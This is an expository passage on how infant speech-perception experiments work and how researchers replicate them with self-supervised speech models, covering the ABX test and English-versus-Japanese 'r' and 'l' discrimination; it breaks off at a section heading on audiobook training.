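# Human psycholinguistic and infant experiments repeated on speech and text models: methods, results and limits

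## How infants are tested, and how the same test is given to a model

Psycholinguistics is the study of how people learn, understand and produce language. Part of it concerns infants, who learn a lot about their language well before they can speak it. During the first year they get better at telling apart the speech sounds of the language around them, and mostly worse at telling apart sounds that only other languages use. Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021), in *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?*, put this decline at six to eight months for vowels and ten to twelve months for consonants. No one teaches infants any of this, and exposure to speech seems to be enough for them to learn it.

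It is hard to establish from infants alone how exposure to speech could be enough for learning, because a baby tolerates only a few minutes of testing and experimenters cannot control what a child hears for a year. Computer models have neither limit, so researchers train them on recorded speech and then test them with versions of experiments on infants and adult listeners. A speech model is a neural network or clustering model that takes recorded sound as input. A text model is a language model that takes written words, characters or phoneme symbols as input. A phoneme is a unit of sound that can change which word is said, like the vowels in "bit" and "bat".

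Most of these models are deliberately small research systems, and their scores don't show what the strongest current AI can do. *Cognitive science in the era of artificial intelligence* (Dupoux, 2018) contrasts ordinary speech technology with a child's experience. Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from 2016, learned from more than 10,000 hours of speech with written transcripts. By age four, a child has heard between 700 and 4,000 hours of speech directed at them, depending on the community, and has had no transcripts. We may learn little about infants from a system that needs transcripts, even if it works very well.

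### Sucking, looking and turning the head

Infants can't press a button marked "same" or "different" as adults can, and listening, unlike looking, has no outward sign. According to the overview *Speech Perception*, this is why infants' speech perception went largely unstudied until the 1970s, when researchers began to link sounds to behaviours babies already show.

In the first method, a baby sucks on a dummy that contains a pressure sensor, and each strong suck plays a syllable. The baby sucks faster for a while, then slows down as the syllable becomes familiar, a decline that psychologists call habituation. The experimenter then switches to a new syllable for some babies and keeps the old one for others. If only the babies who hear the new syllable speed up, they noticed the switch. The method works only if the infant learns that sucking brings the sound, and *High-amplitude sucking and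 newborns* (1997) reports experiments supporting the view that even newborns learn this.

Eimas, Siqueland and colleagues (1971), in *Speech Perception in Infants*, used this method with babies of one and four months. Their synthetic syllables differed in voice-onset time, the delay between the opening of the lips and the start of vocal cord vibration. English-speaking adults hear a short delay as "ba" and a longer one as "pa". A textbook figure of the study, Macmillan's *Categorical perception of speech sounds by infants*, shows the main comparison, between two increases of 20 milliseconds. Babies who had grown used to a delay of 20 milliseconds responded when it rose to 40, which adults hear as a change from "ba" to "pa", but those used to 60 milliseconds did not respond when it rose to 80, where adults hear both delays as "pa".

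With older infants, researchers usually measure looking. They play speech while showing a dull picture on a screen, and use the time the infant spends looking at the picture as a measure of interest in the sound. *An exploratory fNIRS study on directional asymmetry in segmental discrimination* describes such a test with Japanese infants of five and nine months. On each 15-second trial, the infants heard one syllable, such as "la", once a second, in up to ten different recordings so that they could not rely on remembering a single one. The screen showed a checkerboard, and the parent wore headphones playing music to avoid cueing the infant.

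The experimenter needs a rule for when an infant has had enough. In *Revisiting perceptual sensitivity to non-native speech in a diverse sample of bilinguals*, the test phase began once looking had fallen 40 per cent below the infant's longest earlier measurement. The infant then got "same" trials with the old sound and "switch" trials with the new one, and the researchers computed a novelty preference score:

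(looking on switch trials − looking on same trials) ÷ (looking on both together)

An infant who looks for 9 seconds on the "switch" trial and 6 seconds on the "same" trial scores (9 − 6) ÷ (9 + 6) = 0.2. Equal looking times give a score of 0, and looking longer on the "same" trial, which plays the old sound, gives a negative score.

In the conditioned head turn procedure, an assistant keeps the infant busy with toys while a background sound repeats from a loudspeaker at one side. *Perceptual Improvement of Lexical Tones in Infants* repeated it every two seconds. Occasionally a target sound interrupts the background, and if the infant turns to the loudspeaker at that moment, a toy lights up and moves as a reward. Test trials follow a training phase. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception*, which used the method to test whether infants could tell monkeys apart by their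 voices, had 12 trials with a change and 12 without. The trials without a change are needed because an infant who simply turns often will turn on both kinds. For example, an infant who turns on 9 of the 12 change trials and 3 of the 12 others has responded correctly on 18 of 24, or 75 per cent, while random turning would give about 50 per cent.

*A computational model to investigate assumptions in the headturn preference procedure* (Bergmann, ten Bosch and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual setup for testing listening preference, the loosest of these measures. The infant sits in a three-sided booth with a lamp on each wall and a loudspeaker under each side lamp. The centre lamp flashes until the infant looks at it, and then one of the side lamps flashes instead. When the infant turns far enough towards that lamp, speech plays from the same side for as long as the head stays turned. Looking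 away for more than two seconds ends the trial, and the experimenter leaves shorter glances away out of the listening time. Laboratories differ on how far the infant must turn. One published criterion is at least 30 degrees, and another is at least 70.

The best-known use of the procedure is a 1995 study by Peter Jusczyk and Richard Aslin. Infants first heard two words in isolation, either "cup" and "dog" or "feet" and "bike". They then heard six-sentence passages, each built around one of the four words, and listened longer to the passages containing the words they had first heard in isolation. The first phase can also be continuous speech, such as the streams of invented words in the 1996 experiments that Aslin and Saffran (2025) look back on in *Statistical learning*. Kemler Nelson, Jusczyk and colleagues (1995) recommend the procedure for long samples of speech, which do not suit the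 sucking method.

### What a difference in listening time shows

Suppose a group of infants looks four seconds longer, on average, when "la" changes to "ra" than when it doesn't. If they hadn't noticed any difference between the sounds, their looking times would differ only by chance. So they can tell the sounds apart, at least as spoken in that experiment. The result doesn't show how they do it or what they had learned beforehand.

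Habituation cannot establish that infants know two categories, "l" and "r". Feldman and colleagues explain that an infant will succeed as long as the new sound seems acoustically odd after the old one, and a sound can seem odd without belonging to a category. Some of the pattern in the Eimas result probably comes from the way mammalian hearing works. The result looks like stronger evidence for categories because the babies responded only at the place where adults put the boundary. But Feldman and colleagues point out that nonhuman animals, which have not learned the consonants of English, also discriminate voice-onset time best near that boundary.

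Head-turn experiments seem to come closer to testing for categories. Infants who have learned to turn for a change of vowel in one voice also turn for it in new voices, as though they already knew to ignore the voice. But they may learn this during the experiment, because they are rewarded with a moving toy only when they turn for a change of vowel. Patricia Kuhl, who ran the original studies, noticed that infants at first also turned for irrelevant changes of speaker or pitch, but did so less as the session went on. This fits well with this kind of learning, though it does not rule out that infants already knew something about which changes matter.

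The direction of a listening preference can also vary. Bergmann and colleagues compare two studies that tested infants of the same age on words in a changed voice. Infants listened longer to passages with familiar words in one study and to passages without them in the other. Either preference shows discrimination, but if half the infants in a group prefer each kind of passage, the average difference can be zero even though every infant heard the difference. Infants may also hear a difference and have no preference. A null result is therefore much weaker evidence than a positive one.

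Jusczyk and Aslin took their result to mean that infants cut the passages into smaller pieces and found the words among them. Bergmann and colleagues tested whether the behaviour requires such segmentation by building a computer model of an infant in the booth. The model stored the familiarisation words, along with some earlier speech, as counts of how often short acoustic patterns occurred together 20 or 50 milliseconds apart. Each word or whole sentence became one list of slightly more than 100,000 counts. At test, the model compared each whole sentence with everything it had stored, and a separate step converted the strength of the match into a simulated head turn. The model reproduced the infants' behaviour without cutting any sentence into words. Infants may still segment speech, but the listening times cannot prove it. The simulated outcome could also change with the infant's attention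 span and the experimenter's criterion for a sufficient head turn, neither of which involves language.

Another limit is that most of these procedures detect differences between group averages. *Assessing Speech Discrimination in Individual Infants* had to develop special variants of visual habituation to find out whether an individual nine-month-old could tell two very different invented words apart. A model that "matches infants" therefore nearly always matches the average of a few dozen of them.

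### Environment, learner and outcome

A simulation has to specify the ears, brain and months of unrecorded experience that an infant brings to the laboratory. In 2023, Maureen de Seyssel, Marvin Lavechin and Emmanuel Dupoux proposed dividing a simulation into three components: the environment, the learner and the outcome measure. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) adopts the same division.

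The environment is everything that goes into the model. The researcher must choose at least which speech to use, in which language, how much of it and how clean. The amount often stands in for age, so a model trained on more hours of speech counts as an older infant. The material affects how hard the task is. Many studies use audiobooks, in which one adult reads to other adults in a quiet room. These are easier to process than the speech infants hear, which Räsänen notes is typically only 0 to 10 decibels above the background noise. At 0 decibels, the speech and the noise are equally strong. Written input is easier still. Dupoux reports that programs which found word boundaries in error-free phoneme transcripts failed completely on real recordings, where no two utterances of a word are quite alike.

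The learner is the algorithm and its starting state, including anything the designer built in, such as a processing stage that imitates the ear or a mechanism for separating speech from noise. The outcome measure is the test and a standard for judging the result. The standard can be a linguist's annotation of the recordings or the behaviour of infants, and the choice between them may change which model scores best. Räsänen warns that the model that best matches the annotation is not necessarily the best model of a child, since a six-month-old does not parse speech as a trained linguist would.

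Every result depends on the recordings, the algorithm and the test. If a model fails to distinguish "r" from "l", the recordings may have been too noisy, the algorithm too weak or the test too insensitive, and the failure alone is not enough to identify the cause.

### How a speech model learns by prediction

Most recent learners in this field use self-supervised learning, in which the model predicts hidden or future parts of its own input, with no labels from people. When the input is a recording, the program compares each prediction with the actual sound and adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this millions of times over hours of speech. Researchers usually want the representation, the list of numbers that the trained network computes internally for a stretch of input, rather than the prediction.

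Autoregressive predictive coding, which Yu-An Chung and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the simplest version. A preprocessing step turns the recording into frames, one every 10 milliseconds. Each frame lists the sound's energy in each of a set of frequency bands, spaced to imitate human hearing. A recurrent network processes the frames in order, carrying a running summary of the past from each step to the next, and uses that summary to predict the frame k steps ahead. Speech barely changes in 10 milliseconds, so predicting the next frame would be nearly trivial. A larger k forces the network to learn longer patterns. The error is the absolute difference between the predicted and real frames, added up across the bands. With only three bands, a prediction of (2, 5, 1) for a real frame of (3, 5, 3) gives an error of 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

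The network predicts the frame more accurately if it has learned which sounds the language has and which tend to follow which. Encoding the speaker's pitch and background noise, such as a refrigerator's hum, also helps, because these are part of the frame and leaving them out increases the error. Räsänen identifies this as the method's weakness, because it discourages the network from discarding detail that has nothing to do with language.

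Contrastive predictive coding, from Aaron van den Oord and colleagues in 2018, gets round this by having the network predict its own representations instead of the sound. An encoder turns the waveform into a vector (a list of numbers) every 10 milliseconds or so. A second, recurrent part summarises the vectors up to the present and predicts what the encoder will produce a few steps later. There is an obvious way to cheat, which is for the encoder to output the same vector for everything, so that every prediction is perfect. The contrastive part of the method closes that route. The network must pick the true future vector out of a line-up with false ones taken from other moments in the speech. Each candidate gets a score s for how well it fits the prediction, and the training minimises

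loss = −log [ exp(s of the true future) ÷ sum of exp(s) over all candidates ]

With one true candidate and two false ones, an encoder that outputs a constant gives all three the same score, so the fraction is 1/3 and the loss is 1.10. If the true candidate scores 2 and the false ones 0, the fraction is about 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24. A constant vector now does badly, so the encoder has to keep whatever distinguishes the real continuation from the false ones. It can drop the rest, including background noise that doesn't help identify the real continuation.

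A third family of models learns to predict masked, or blanked-out, stretches of a recording from the sound on both sides. wav2vec 2.0, a system from Facebook's AI laboratory, picks the right content for each gap from a set of candidates, much as in contrastive predictive coding. In HuBERT, from the same laboratory, a clustering program first sorts short stretches of sound into numbered groups, and the network predicts the group number of each masked stretch. Both systems can use sound that comes after the gap, an advantage that someone listening to speech as it unfolds does not have.

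None of these objectives includes phonemes, syllables or words, so a model that comes to represent them does so because they help with prediction. Räsänen reports that both predictive coding methods learn representations from which a simple classifier can identify the speech sound and the speaker separately, whereas the two are mixed together in the raw spectrum. Unlike a child, who hears each year of speech only once, the models usually work best after several passes over the same recordings.

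### The ABX test

Testing an infant's response to a sound requires equipment such as a booth and a flashing lamp. Testing a network requires something comparable, which Dupoux calls a task interface, a function that takes the internal states a stimulus produces and returns an answer. The interface should add no information of its own, which is hard to achieve. The original papers on predictive coding measured phonetic information by training a classifier on the network's representations, using the correct phoneme labels. This shows that the information is present, but the classifier has also learned from the labels, much as the infant learns from the moving toy.

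The ABX test, which Thomas Schatz and colleagues introduced in 2013, involves no training. It takes three recordings. A and X contain the same sequence of sounds, say "bat", spoken on different occasions, and B contains a sequence that differs in one sound, say "bit". Write d(A,X) for the distance between the model's representations of A and X. The trial is a success if

d(A,X) < d(B,X)

and a failure if the inequality goes the other way. Say that a model represents each recording by two numbers, with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and X = (0.8, 0.3). Using ordinary straight-line distance:

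d(A,X) = √[(1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.3)²] = √0.13 ≈ 0.36

d(B,X) = √[(0 − 0.8)² + (1 − 0.3)²] = √1.13 ≈ 1.06

X is closer to A, so the trial succeeds. If the model had represented this second "bat" as (0.4, 0.7), X would have been about 0.92 from A and 0.50 from B, and the trial would have failed. The model's ABX accuracy is the percentage of thousands of such trials that succeed. A model whose representations carry no information about the contrast scores about 50 per cent.

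Real representations have hundreds of numbers for every 10 milliseconds, and two recordings rarely last equally long. Researchers usually stretch one sequence against the other until similar moments line up, then average the distances between the paired vectors. They can also make the test harder by taking A and B from one speaker and X from another. The two speakers' recordings of "bat" must then be closer together than one speaker's "bat" and the other's "bit", which they will not be if the representation mostly reflects voices.

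ABX accuracy, like an infant's looking time, shows discrimination but not categorization. The score will be good as long as X tends to fall nearer to A than to B, whether the sounds form two tight clusters or one continuous spread. The test also ignores how much nearer X is to A. A trial with distances of 0.500 and 0.501 counts as much as the worked example above, though an infant is unlikely to respond to so small a difference.

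### The spot-the-word test and the linking assumption

For words the usual test compares probabilities. The researcher pairs a real word with an invented one that resembles it, such as "camp" and "pamp", and the model assigns a probability to each. The trial is a success if

P("camp") > P("pamp")

and the score is the percentage of pairs on which the real word wins, again with 50 per cent as chance. If a model gives "camp" a probability of 0.002 and "pamp" 0.0005, it has spotted the word. Both numbers are tiny, and only their order counts. The invented word has to follow the sound patterns of the language and match the real one in syllable structure. Otherwise the model could win by knowing which sound sequences are common, without knowing any words.

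A text model estimates the probability of each next symbol, and multiplying these estimates along a word gives the word's probability. A speech model needs an extra stage, and Räsänen describes the one that Lavechin and colleagues use. A clustering program sorts the model's representations into groups and replaces each vector with its group's number, which turns a recording into a string of whole numbers. A second network then learns to predict the next number, as a language model predicts the next word. A speech synthesiser produces the test words in several voices.

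A linking assumption is a claim that connects a quantity measured in a model, such as a distance or a probability, to a behaviour measured in a person. For example, researchers might assume that the further apart a model places two sounds, the longer infants will look when one replaces the other. Any comparison between a model's score and a human result depends on such an assumption, whether or not the researchers state it.

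## Telling English "r" from "l" after hearing English or Japanese

Japanese has a single consonant where English has "r" and "l", and adults who grew up with Japanese often confuse "rock" with "lock". Even long training may not eliminate the confusion. Infants learning Japanese show the first signs of this difficulty before they say a word. If they acquire it just by listening, a model trained only on recorded speech should show it too.

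### What the infants did

In a classic 1984 study, Janet Werker and Richard Tees showed that infants lose the ability to distinguish foreign speech sounds. They tested infants from English-speaking homes on pairs of consonants that English does not distinguish. One pair was two Hindi "t" sounds, one made with the tongue against the teeth and the other with the tongue curled back. Another was two "k"-like sounds from Nthlakampx, a Salish language of British Columbia. Most infants could tell the sounds apart at six to eight months, but few could at ten to twelve months. Infants learning Hindi could still hear the Hindi difference at that age. *How Do Infants Become Experts at Native Speech Perception* (2015) mentions dozens of later studies with similar results for consonants, vowels and tones.

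In *Infants show a facilitation effect for native language phonetic perception* (2006), Patricia Kuhl and colleagues tested whether American and Japanese infants could tell synthetic "ra" from "la". They used the conditioned head turn procedure, in which infants who turn their heads when the sound changes get to see a moving toy. *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories* (Schatz, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) gives the approximate scores. At six to eight months, both groups answered correctly on about 65 per cent of trials. At ten to twelve months, the American infants scored about 75 per cent and the Japanese infants about 60 per cent.

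Every group scored above the 50 per cent expected by chance, so the older Japanese infants could still hear the difference. The older American infants scored 15 points higher than the older Japanese infants. About 10 of those points came from the Americans' improvement, and the Japanese drop of about 5 points was not statistically significant. Kuhl nevertheless describes it as a decline in *Is speech learning 'gated' by social brain*, and Tsushima and colleagues had found a significant decline in Japanese infants in 1994. Whether Japanese infants get worse matters because several models get better at telling "r" from "l" after hearing Japanese.

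### The older explanation

One natural explanation is that infants have already learned the consonants and vowels of their language. A Japanese infant would then hear both English sounds as examples of one Japanese consonant, while an American infant would hear two consonants. Schatz and colleagues call this the phonetic category hypothesis. They define a phonetic category as lasting about as long as a vowel or consonant and being somewhat abstract. If one speaker says the same word ten times, the vowel in the middle should belong to the same category each time, even though no two recordings are identical.

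Infants would have to find these categories without being told how many there are. *Modeling the Development of Audiovisual Cue Integration in Speech Perception* gives the example of voicing, the property that separates "b" from "p", for which English has two categories and Thai has three. The most influential proposal is distributional learning. If we measured thousands of consonants on some acoustic scale and plotted how often each value occurred, the plot should have two humps for a language with two categories on that scale, but only one for a language with a single category. An infant who kept track of these frequencies could infer the categories from them.

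Jessica Maye, Janet Werker and LouAnn Gerken tested this in 2002 with infants of six and eight months, using syllables that ran in small steps from "ta" to "da". Some infants heard a distribution with two peaks, one near each end of the series, while others heard a distribution with a single peak in the middle. After this short laboratory exposure, only the infants in the first group could tell "ta" from "da".

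In ordinary speech, the same consonant sounds different from speaker to speaker and from word to word, and nothing in the signal reliably marks where it ends and the next sound begins. Early computer models of distributional learning avoided both problems by starting from a few measurements of sounds that someone had already cut out of the recording. These models stopped finding the right categories when researchers gave them more realistic speech. Many researchers concluded that infants must have extra help, for instance from words they already recognise. Schatz and colleagues suspected that the learning mechanism was fine, but that researchers were wrong to expect it to produce phonetic categories.

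### A model that clusters slices of sound

They trained separate models on English and on Japanese. For each language, they used one collection of people reading news articles aloud (19.5 hours, 96 speakers) and one of spontaneous speech (a little over 9 hours, 20 speakers). They matched the English and Japanese collections for total duration, number and gender of speakers, and amount of speech per speaker, so that any difference between the models would probably be due to the language. The speech was continuous, with no transcripts or marked boundaries. It was also cleaner than what a baby hears, because each recording had one adult speaking close to a good microphone.

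The program takes a 25-millisecond slice of the recording every 10 milliseconds and describes it with 39 numbers. Thirteen summarise how the sound's energy is spread over low and high frequencies. The other 26 measure how fast those thirteen are changing, and how fast that change is speeding up or slowing down. Each slice is a point in a 39-dimensional space, and ten hours of speech gives about 3.6 million points.

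The learner is a Gaussian mixture model, which represents these points as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Training adjusts each cluster's centre, shape and weight to make the recorded slices more probable. The program starts with ten clusters and splits or merges them to fit the data. This is distributional learning, as in the experiment with "ta" and "da", but it uses raw slices of sound instead of whole consonants.

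After training, the model represents a new slice x by its probability of belonging to each cluster:

probability of cluster k = (weight of k × density of k at x) ÷ sum of (weight × density at x) over all clusters

If three clusters have products of weight and density of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, the slice is represented by the list (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A consonant lasting several slices becomes a sequence of such lists. Two consonants are far apart if their lists put the probability on different clusters.

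Schatz and colleagues then ran the ABX test on "r" and "l" from English speakers who were not in any model's training data. Within each trial, all the sounds came from one speaker and had the same neighbouring sounds. They report the error rate across trials.

*Infant phonetic learning as perceptual space learning* (Matusevych, Schatz and colleagues, 2023) later repeated the simulation and gives exact figures. The English-trained models made 10.0 per cent errors on "r" and "l", and the Japanese-trained models 14.1 per cent. Averaged over all pairs of English consonants, the error rates were closer, at 8.3 and 9.3 per cent, so a general advantage on English recordings could account for only some of the gap. Schatz and colleagues also used "w" and "y", as in "wet" and "yet", as a control, because Japanese has both sounds. The Japanese-trained models had no comparable disadvantage on that pair.

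The gap between English-trained and Japanese-trained models on "r" and "l" appeared reliably after one hour of training speech and widened with more. It also appeared with the same syllables that Kuhl's infants had heard. With little training, "ra" and "la" were about equally far apart in all the models. With more training, the distance grew sharply in the English-trained models but hardly changed in the Japanese-trained ones. This is close to Kuhl's result, in which only the American infants improved significantly.

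The models match infants less well with natural speech. There the Japanese-trained models also improved as they were trained on more Japanese, while Kuhl's Japanese infants did not improve. In the paper's supplement, Schatz and colleagues also ran the ABX test directly on the 39 numbers, without any learning, and this separated "r" from "l" better than the English-trained models did. Training in either language therefore made the models worse at this contrast than the unprocessed sound, and Japanese training did so more than English training. American infants, however, get better at it. Perhaps the models needed more speech, or infants may combine what they have learned with a fairly raw impression of the sound. The paper leaves the explanation open.

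Schatz and colleagues also used this method to make predictions. They looked for contrasts on which the English and Japanese models differed significantly in every combination of read and spontaneous speech, and on which the difference did not shrink with more training. Only three English contrasts met both criteria: "r" versus "l", the vowel of "bird" versus that of "bit", and the vowel of "bird" versus that of "but". No Japanese contrast qualified as harder for American infants. The researchers knew of no experiment that had tested the predictions about the "bird" vowel by comparing American and Japanese infants.

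### Units too short to be consonants

Schatz and colleagues checked in three ways whether the models had learned "r" and "l" as categories. Each time, they compared the clusters with the output of an ordinary speech recogniser that they had trained on transcripts.

The models ended with between 444 and 899 clusters, while the transcripts use 39 phonemes for English and 37 for Japanese. A category can be finer than a phoneme, since the "t" in "top" differs from the "t" in "stop", but no analysis of either language has close to this many categories.

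They also measured how long a cluster stayed the most probable one. The average was about a quarter of the length of a phoneme, so a single vowel passes through several clusters. Phonemes in the read recordings lasted about 92 milliseconds.

The last check tested whether the clusters were abstract enough to be phonetic categories. The researchers took ten recordings of one word, such as "billion" or "hundred", and looked up the most probable cluster at the midpoint of its central sound. If the clusters were phonetic categories, all ten recordings should give the same one. On average, ten repetitions by one speaker gave about two clusters, and recordings by ten different speakers gave about three. Bad recordings cannot explain the result, because the speech recogniser reliably used one category for repetitions by the same speaker. The scoring also favoured low counts, because if the midpoints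 seemed misaligned, the researchers could substitute any cluster that had been most probable up to 46 milliseconds earlier or later, provided this lowered the count.

The clusters were still unlike phonemes when the models had fewer of them. Training on a tenth of the speech cut the number of clusters to about a quarter, and the gap on "r" and "l" remained. But the clusters still lasted only about a quarter as long as a phoneme and varied far more between repetitions than the recogniser's categories did.

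### Whether infants have categories at all

A model can therefore reproduce the difference between American and Japanese infants without having categories for "r" and "l". This makes the infants' behaviour weaker evidence that they have such categories, though they may still have them. Feldman and colleagues, four researchers who had all worked on that model, argue more broadly that categories come later.

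On their account, an infant first learns a perceptual space, a kind of map on which sounds that seem more different are farther apart. Experience with a language stretches the map in some directions and shrinks it in others. The main difference between English "r" and "l" is in the third formant, one of the frequency bands that the shape of the mouth and throat strengthens. Adult English listeners are more sensitive to changes in the third formant than in the second, whereas adult Japanese listeners are about equally sensitive to both. An infant could acquire such a bias without drawing any borders between sounds on the map. The borders could come years later, when the child knows many words and can use the fact that "rock" and "lock" mean different things.

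Their main evidence is timing. If categories caused the changes of the first year, other signs of categories should appear at the same time. One sign is a sharp boundary when listeners label sounds that run in small steps from one consonant to another. The few studies that managed to test this in infants found very shallow boundaries, and the boundaries keep getting steeper between the ages of three and seven. Another sign is a peak in discrimination where two categories meet. English-learning infants have this peak between "ba" and "pa", but a pooled analysis of infant studies did not find that it sharpens during the first year.

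Defenders of early categories can argue that labelling sounds is hard for small children, so a shallow boundary may reflect the task more than the child's knowledge. Feldman and colleagues accept that task difficulty explains part of why the boundary later steepens. But they point out that the steepening depends on which sounds and acoustic cues the experimenter tests, and a general improvement at the task should not depend on these. Some evidence also supports early categories directly. Six-month-old Americans, like adults, discriminate vowels less well close to a typical "ee" than close to an untypical one. In one study, French infants' discrimination of voicing shifted between four and eight months in the direction that category learning predicts.

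The experiment with "ta" and "da" is probably the best-known evidence on the defender's side, though it is consistent with both accounts. It shows that infants are sensitive to how often sounds occur, but not what they learn from those frequencies. The model of Schatz and colleagues also learns from the distribution of sounds. Hearing a distribution with two peaks might teach an infant two categories, or it might only stretch the perceptual space between the peaks.

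The failure of earlier models to find categories in real speech is weak evidence too. Schatz and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a working model doesn't prove that none is possible, and engineers have partly solved the problems of finding boundaries and ignoring who is speaking. Hitczenko and Feldman (2022) report that natural speech contains the signal infants need to learn which contrasts their language uses. Infants may also have help from words well before their first birthday. Swingley (2021) describes infants making substantial progress in learning the meanings of many early words in the same months that their perception of consonants and vowels changes.

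Early categories seem to be an assumption that current evidence has neither proven nor refuted. Feldman and colleagues claim little more than this, and say that few data yet distinguish between the two accounts.

### Other learners and other languages

Many different programs could implement perceptual space learning, and a single contrast is a weak test of any of them. Matusevych and colleagues therefore compared five models on three contrasts. For each contrast, researchers had already tested infants whose language has it and infants whose language lacks it.

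Besides "r" and "l", they used the Mandarin consonants written "x" and "q" in the Latin alphabet, which differ roughly like the first sounds of "sheep" and "cheap". Infants learning Mandarin and infants learning English do equally well on these at six to eight months, but the Mandarin learners do better at ten to twelve months. The remaining contrast was between two Catalan "e" vowels. Infants from Catalan-speaking and Spanish-speaking homes both told them apart at four months, but at eight months only the Catalan group did.

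One of the models was the clustering model, and the others were autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce the sound they are given. The basic version reproduces one slice at a time. A correspondence autoencoder takes a slice from one recording of a word and is trained to produce the matching slice from another recording of it. To do this well, the network must drop whatever differs between the recordings, such as the voice, and keep what belongs to the word. Matusevych and colleagues also built a recurrent version of each autoencoder, which reads a word-length stretch of sound and compresses it into a single list of numbers.

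The table gives the error rates Matusevych and colleagues found. The first figure in each pair is for the model trained on the language that has the contrast. If the models match the infants, that figure should be significantly lower than the second.

| Model | Learns from pairs of matching words | "r" and "l": English-trained, Japanese-trained | Mandarin "x" and "q": Mandarin-trained, English-trained |
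|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | no | 10.0, 14.1 (match) | 19.2, 21.1 (match) |
| Autoencoder | no | 6.1, 6.1 (no difference) | 18.1, 18.1 (no difference) |
| Correspondence autoencoder | yes | 5.8, 8.2 (match) | 16.1, 16.0 (no difference) |
| Recurrent autoencoder | no | 19.7, 16.2 (wrong direction) | 26.6, 30.0 (match) |
| Recurrent correspondence autoencoder | yes | 13.4, 19.2 (match) | 25.9, 30.5 (match) |

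The basic autoencoder makes the fewest errors. It separates "r" from "l" better than the clustering model does, but it does so equally well whether it was trained on English or Japanese, perhaps because it mostly copies the sound and learns little about the language. The recurrent correspondence autoencoder makes more than twice as many errors but matches the infants on both contrasts.

No model reproduced the infant pattern for the Catalan vowels. The recordings may be the reason, since each model had less than eight hours of speech to learn from and the transcripts used to locate the vowels were poor. Even a speech recogniser trained on Catalan with transcripts had an error rate of about 31.5 per cent on this contrast. But the rate was about 41 per cent for a recogniser trained on Spanish, so a native-language advantage can be learned from these recordings, although none of the five models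 learned it.

Both kinds of autoencoder failed the tests on "r" and "l" when trained without matching words and passed when trained with them. This fits the idea that infants use familiar words to learn sounds. However, the word pairs came from transcripts, whereas an infant has to find them unaided. The clustering model matched the same two infant results without using words, so word pairs are evidently not necessary. Training on words also didn't produce clear categories. The researchers could not easily divide the internal space of the recurrent correspondence autoencoder into regions for English consonants and vowels, and information about these categories seemed, if anything, easier to extract from the clustering model.

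Two quite different ways of learning therefore explain the same infant data equally well. Matusevych and colleagues searched for English contrasts for which the models make different predictions about Japanese infants. The clustering model predicts reliable trouble only with contrasts that involve "r" or the vowel of "bird". The word-based model, the recurrent correspondence autoencoder, also predicts trouble with "f" against "s", "f" against "z", and several contrasts with the vowel of "but". If Japanese infants had difficulty telling "f" from "s" but not with contrasts involving the vowel of "bird", that would favor the word-based model over the clustering model.

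### Giving the model something to start with

All these comparisons were made at the end of training, but models often take a different course from infants to get there. In *Input matters in the modeling of early phonetic learning*, Li, Schatz and colleagues (2020) trained the clustering model on a single speaker, and its discrimination of "r" and "l" rose and then fell, a pattern that no one has reported in infants. Poli, Schatz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modeling the initial state of early phonetic learning in infants* that models usually begin with almost no ability to tell speech sounds apart, so they can do little but improve. Infants begin with a good deal of ability, some of which they can lose.

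Researchers disagree about how well newborns can tell speech sounds apart. The theory that they can discriminate every contrast in the world's languages and lose those they don't hear can't be quite right, because infants fail on some pairs, such as "s" and "th", and keep some foreign contrasts indefinitely. A popular alternative is that they start with rough abilities, which experience then sharpens or weakens. Most models implement a third theory, in which the ability comes almost entirely from experience. Experiments may also overestimate infants' abilities, because researchers leave out babies who cry, fall asleep or stop paying attention. Susan Nittrouer argued in 2001 that some of these babies may be uncooperative because they can't hear the difference.

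Poli and colleagues used contrastive predictive coding, in which a network learns to pick the true continuation of a recording from several candidates. Some of their models started from random settings, while others first trained on 500 hours of animal calls, vehicles, rain and other everyday sounds, with human voices and music removed. All the models then trained on between 1 and 500 hours of either English or Japanese. The upper limit of 500 hours is within the range of estimates of how much speech an infant hears in its first year, which run from 60 to 1,000 hours.

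Before hearing any speech, the models trained on ambient sounds averaged a surprisingly high 92.4 per cent accuracy over the sound contrasts in English and Japanese, against 62.3 per cent for the models with random settings. A network can apparently learn most of what it needs to tell human speech sounds apart from how sounds in general unfold over time.

Without pretraining, the English-trained and Japanese-trained models both improved at telling "r" from "l", and the gap between them widened. With pretraining, the English-trained models improved while the Japanese-trained ones stayed level. The two groups of pretrained models did not differ significantly after one hour of speech, like the infants at six to eight months, but did from four hours onwards, like the infants at ten to twelve months. Poli and colleagues rightly consider this the better fit at both ages. The level performance of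 the Japanese-trained models matches Kuhl's experiment, in which Japanese infants showed no significant change, but not Tsushima's, in which they declined significantly. The control contrast was also less clean with pretraining, because the models differed significantly by training language on "w" and "y" at several amounts of speech, although both languages have those sounds.

In a second experiment, the models were first trained on 500 hours of European Parliament recordings in 18 languages, excluding English and other Germanic languages. Their overall starting accuracy was about the same as after training on ambient sounds such as rain and traffic, but their accuracy on "r" and "l" was slightly lower. The models then trained on Japanese improved on the contrast instead of staying level. How a model's accuracy changes during training seems to depend heavily on its starting accuracy.

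Poli and colleagues eventually produced a decline by training models fully on one language and then switching them to the other. The models that moved from English to Japanese got worse at telling "r" from "l", but stayed about as good at telling "w" from "y". This shows that the same algorithm can make a model worse at a contrast as well as better, if the model starts out good enough. The experiment doesn't model a newborn, because no infant is born already knowing English.

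## The native-language advantage with audiobooks and with home recordings

After training on about twenty hours of news articles read aloud, a clustering model separated English "r" from "l" better if the speech was English than if it was Japanese. A child hears far more speech than that, much of it in noisier places, and learns words from it as well as sounds. Marvin Lavechin and colleagues built a model called STELA to test how much a single learner could learn from as much speech as a child hears. When trained on audiobooks, STELA showed a native-language advantage, meaning that models trained on a language discriminated its sounds better than models trained on another language. The same kind of model did not show the same advantage when trained on recordings from children's homes.

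### Learning from 3,200 hours of audiobooks

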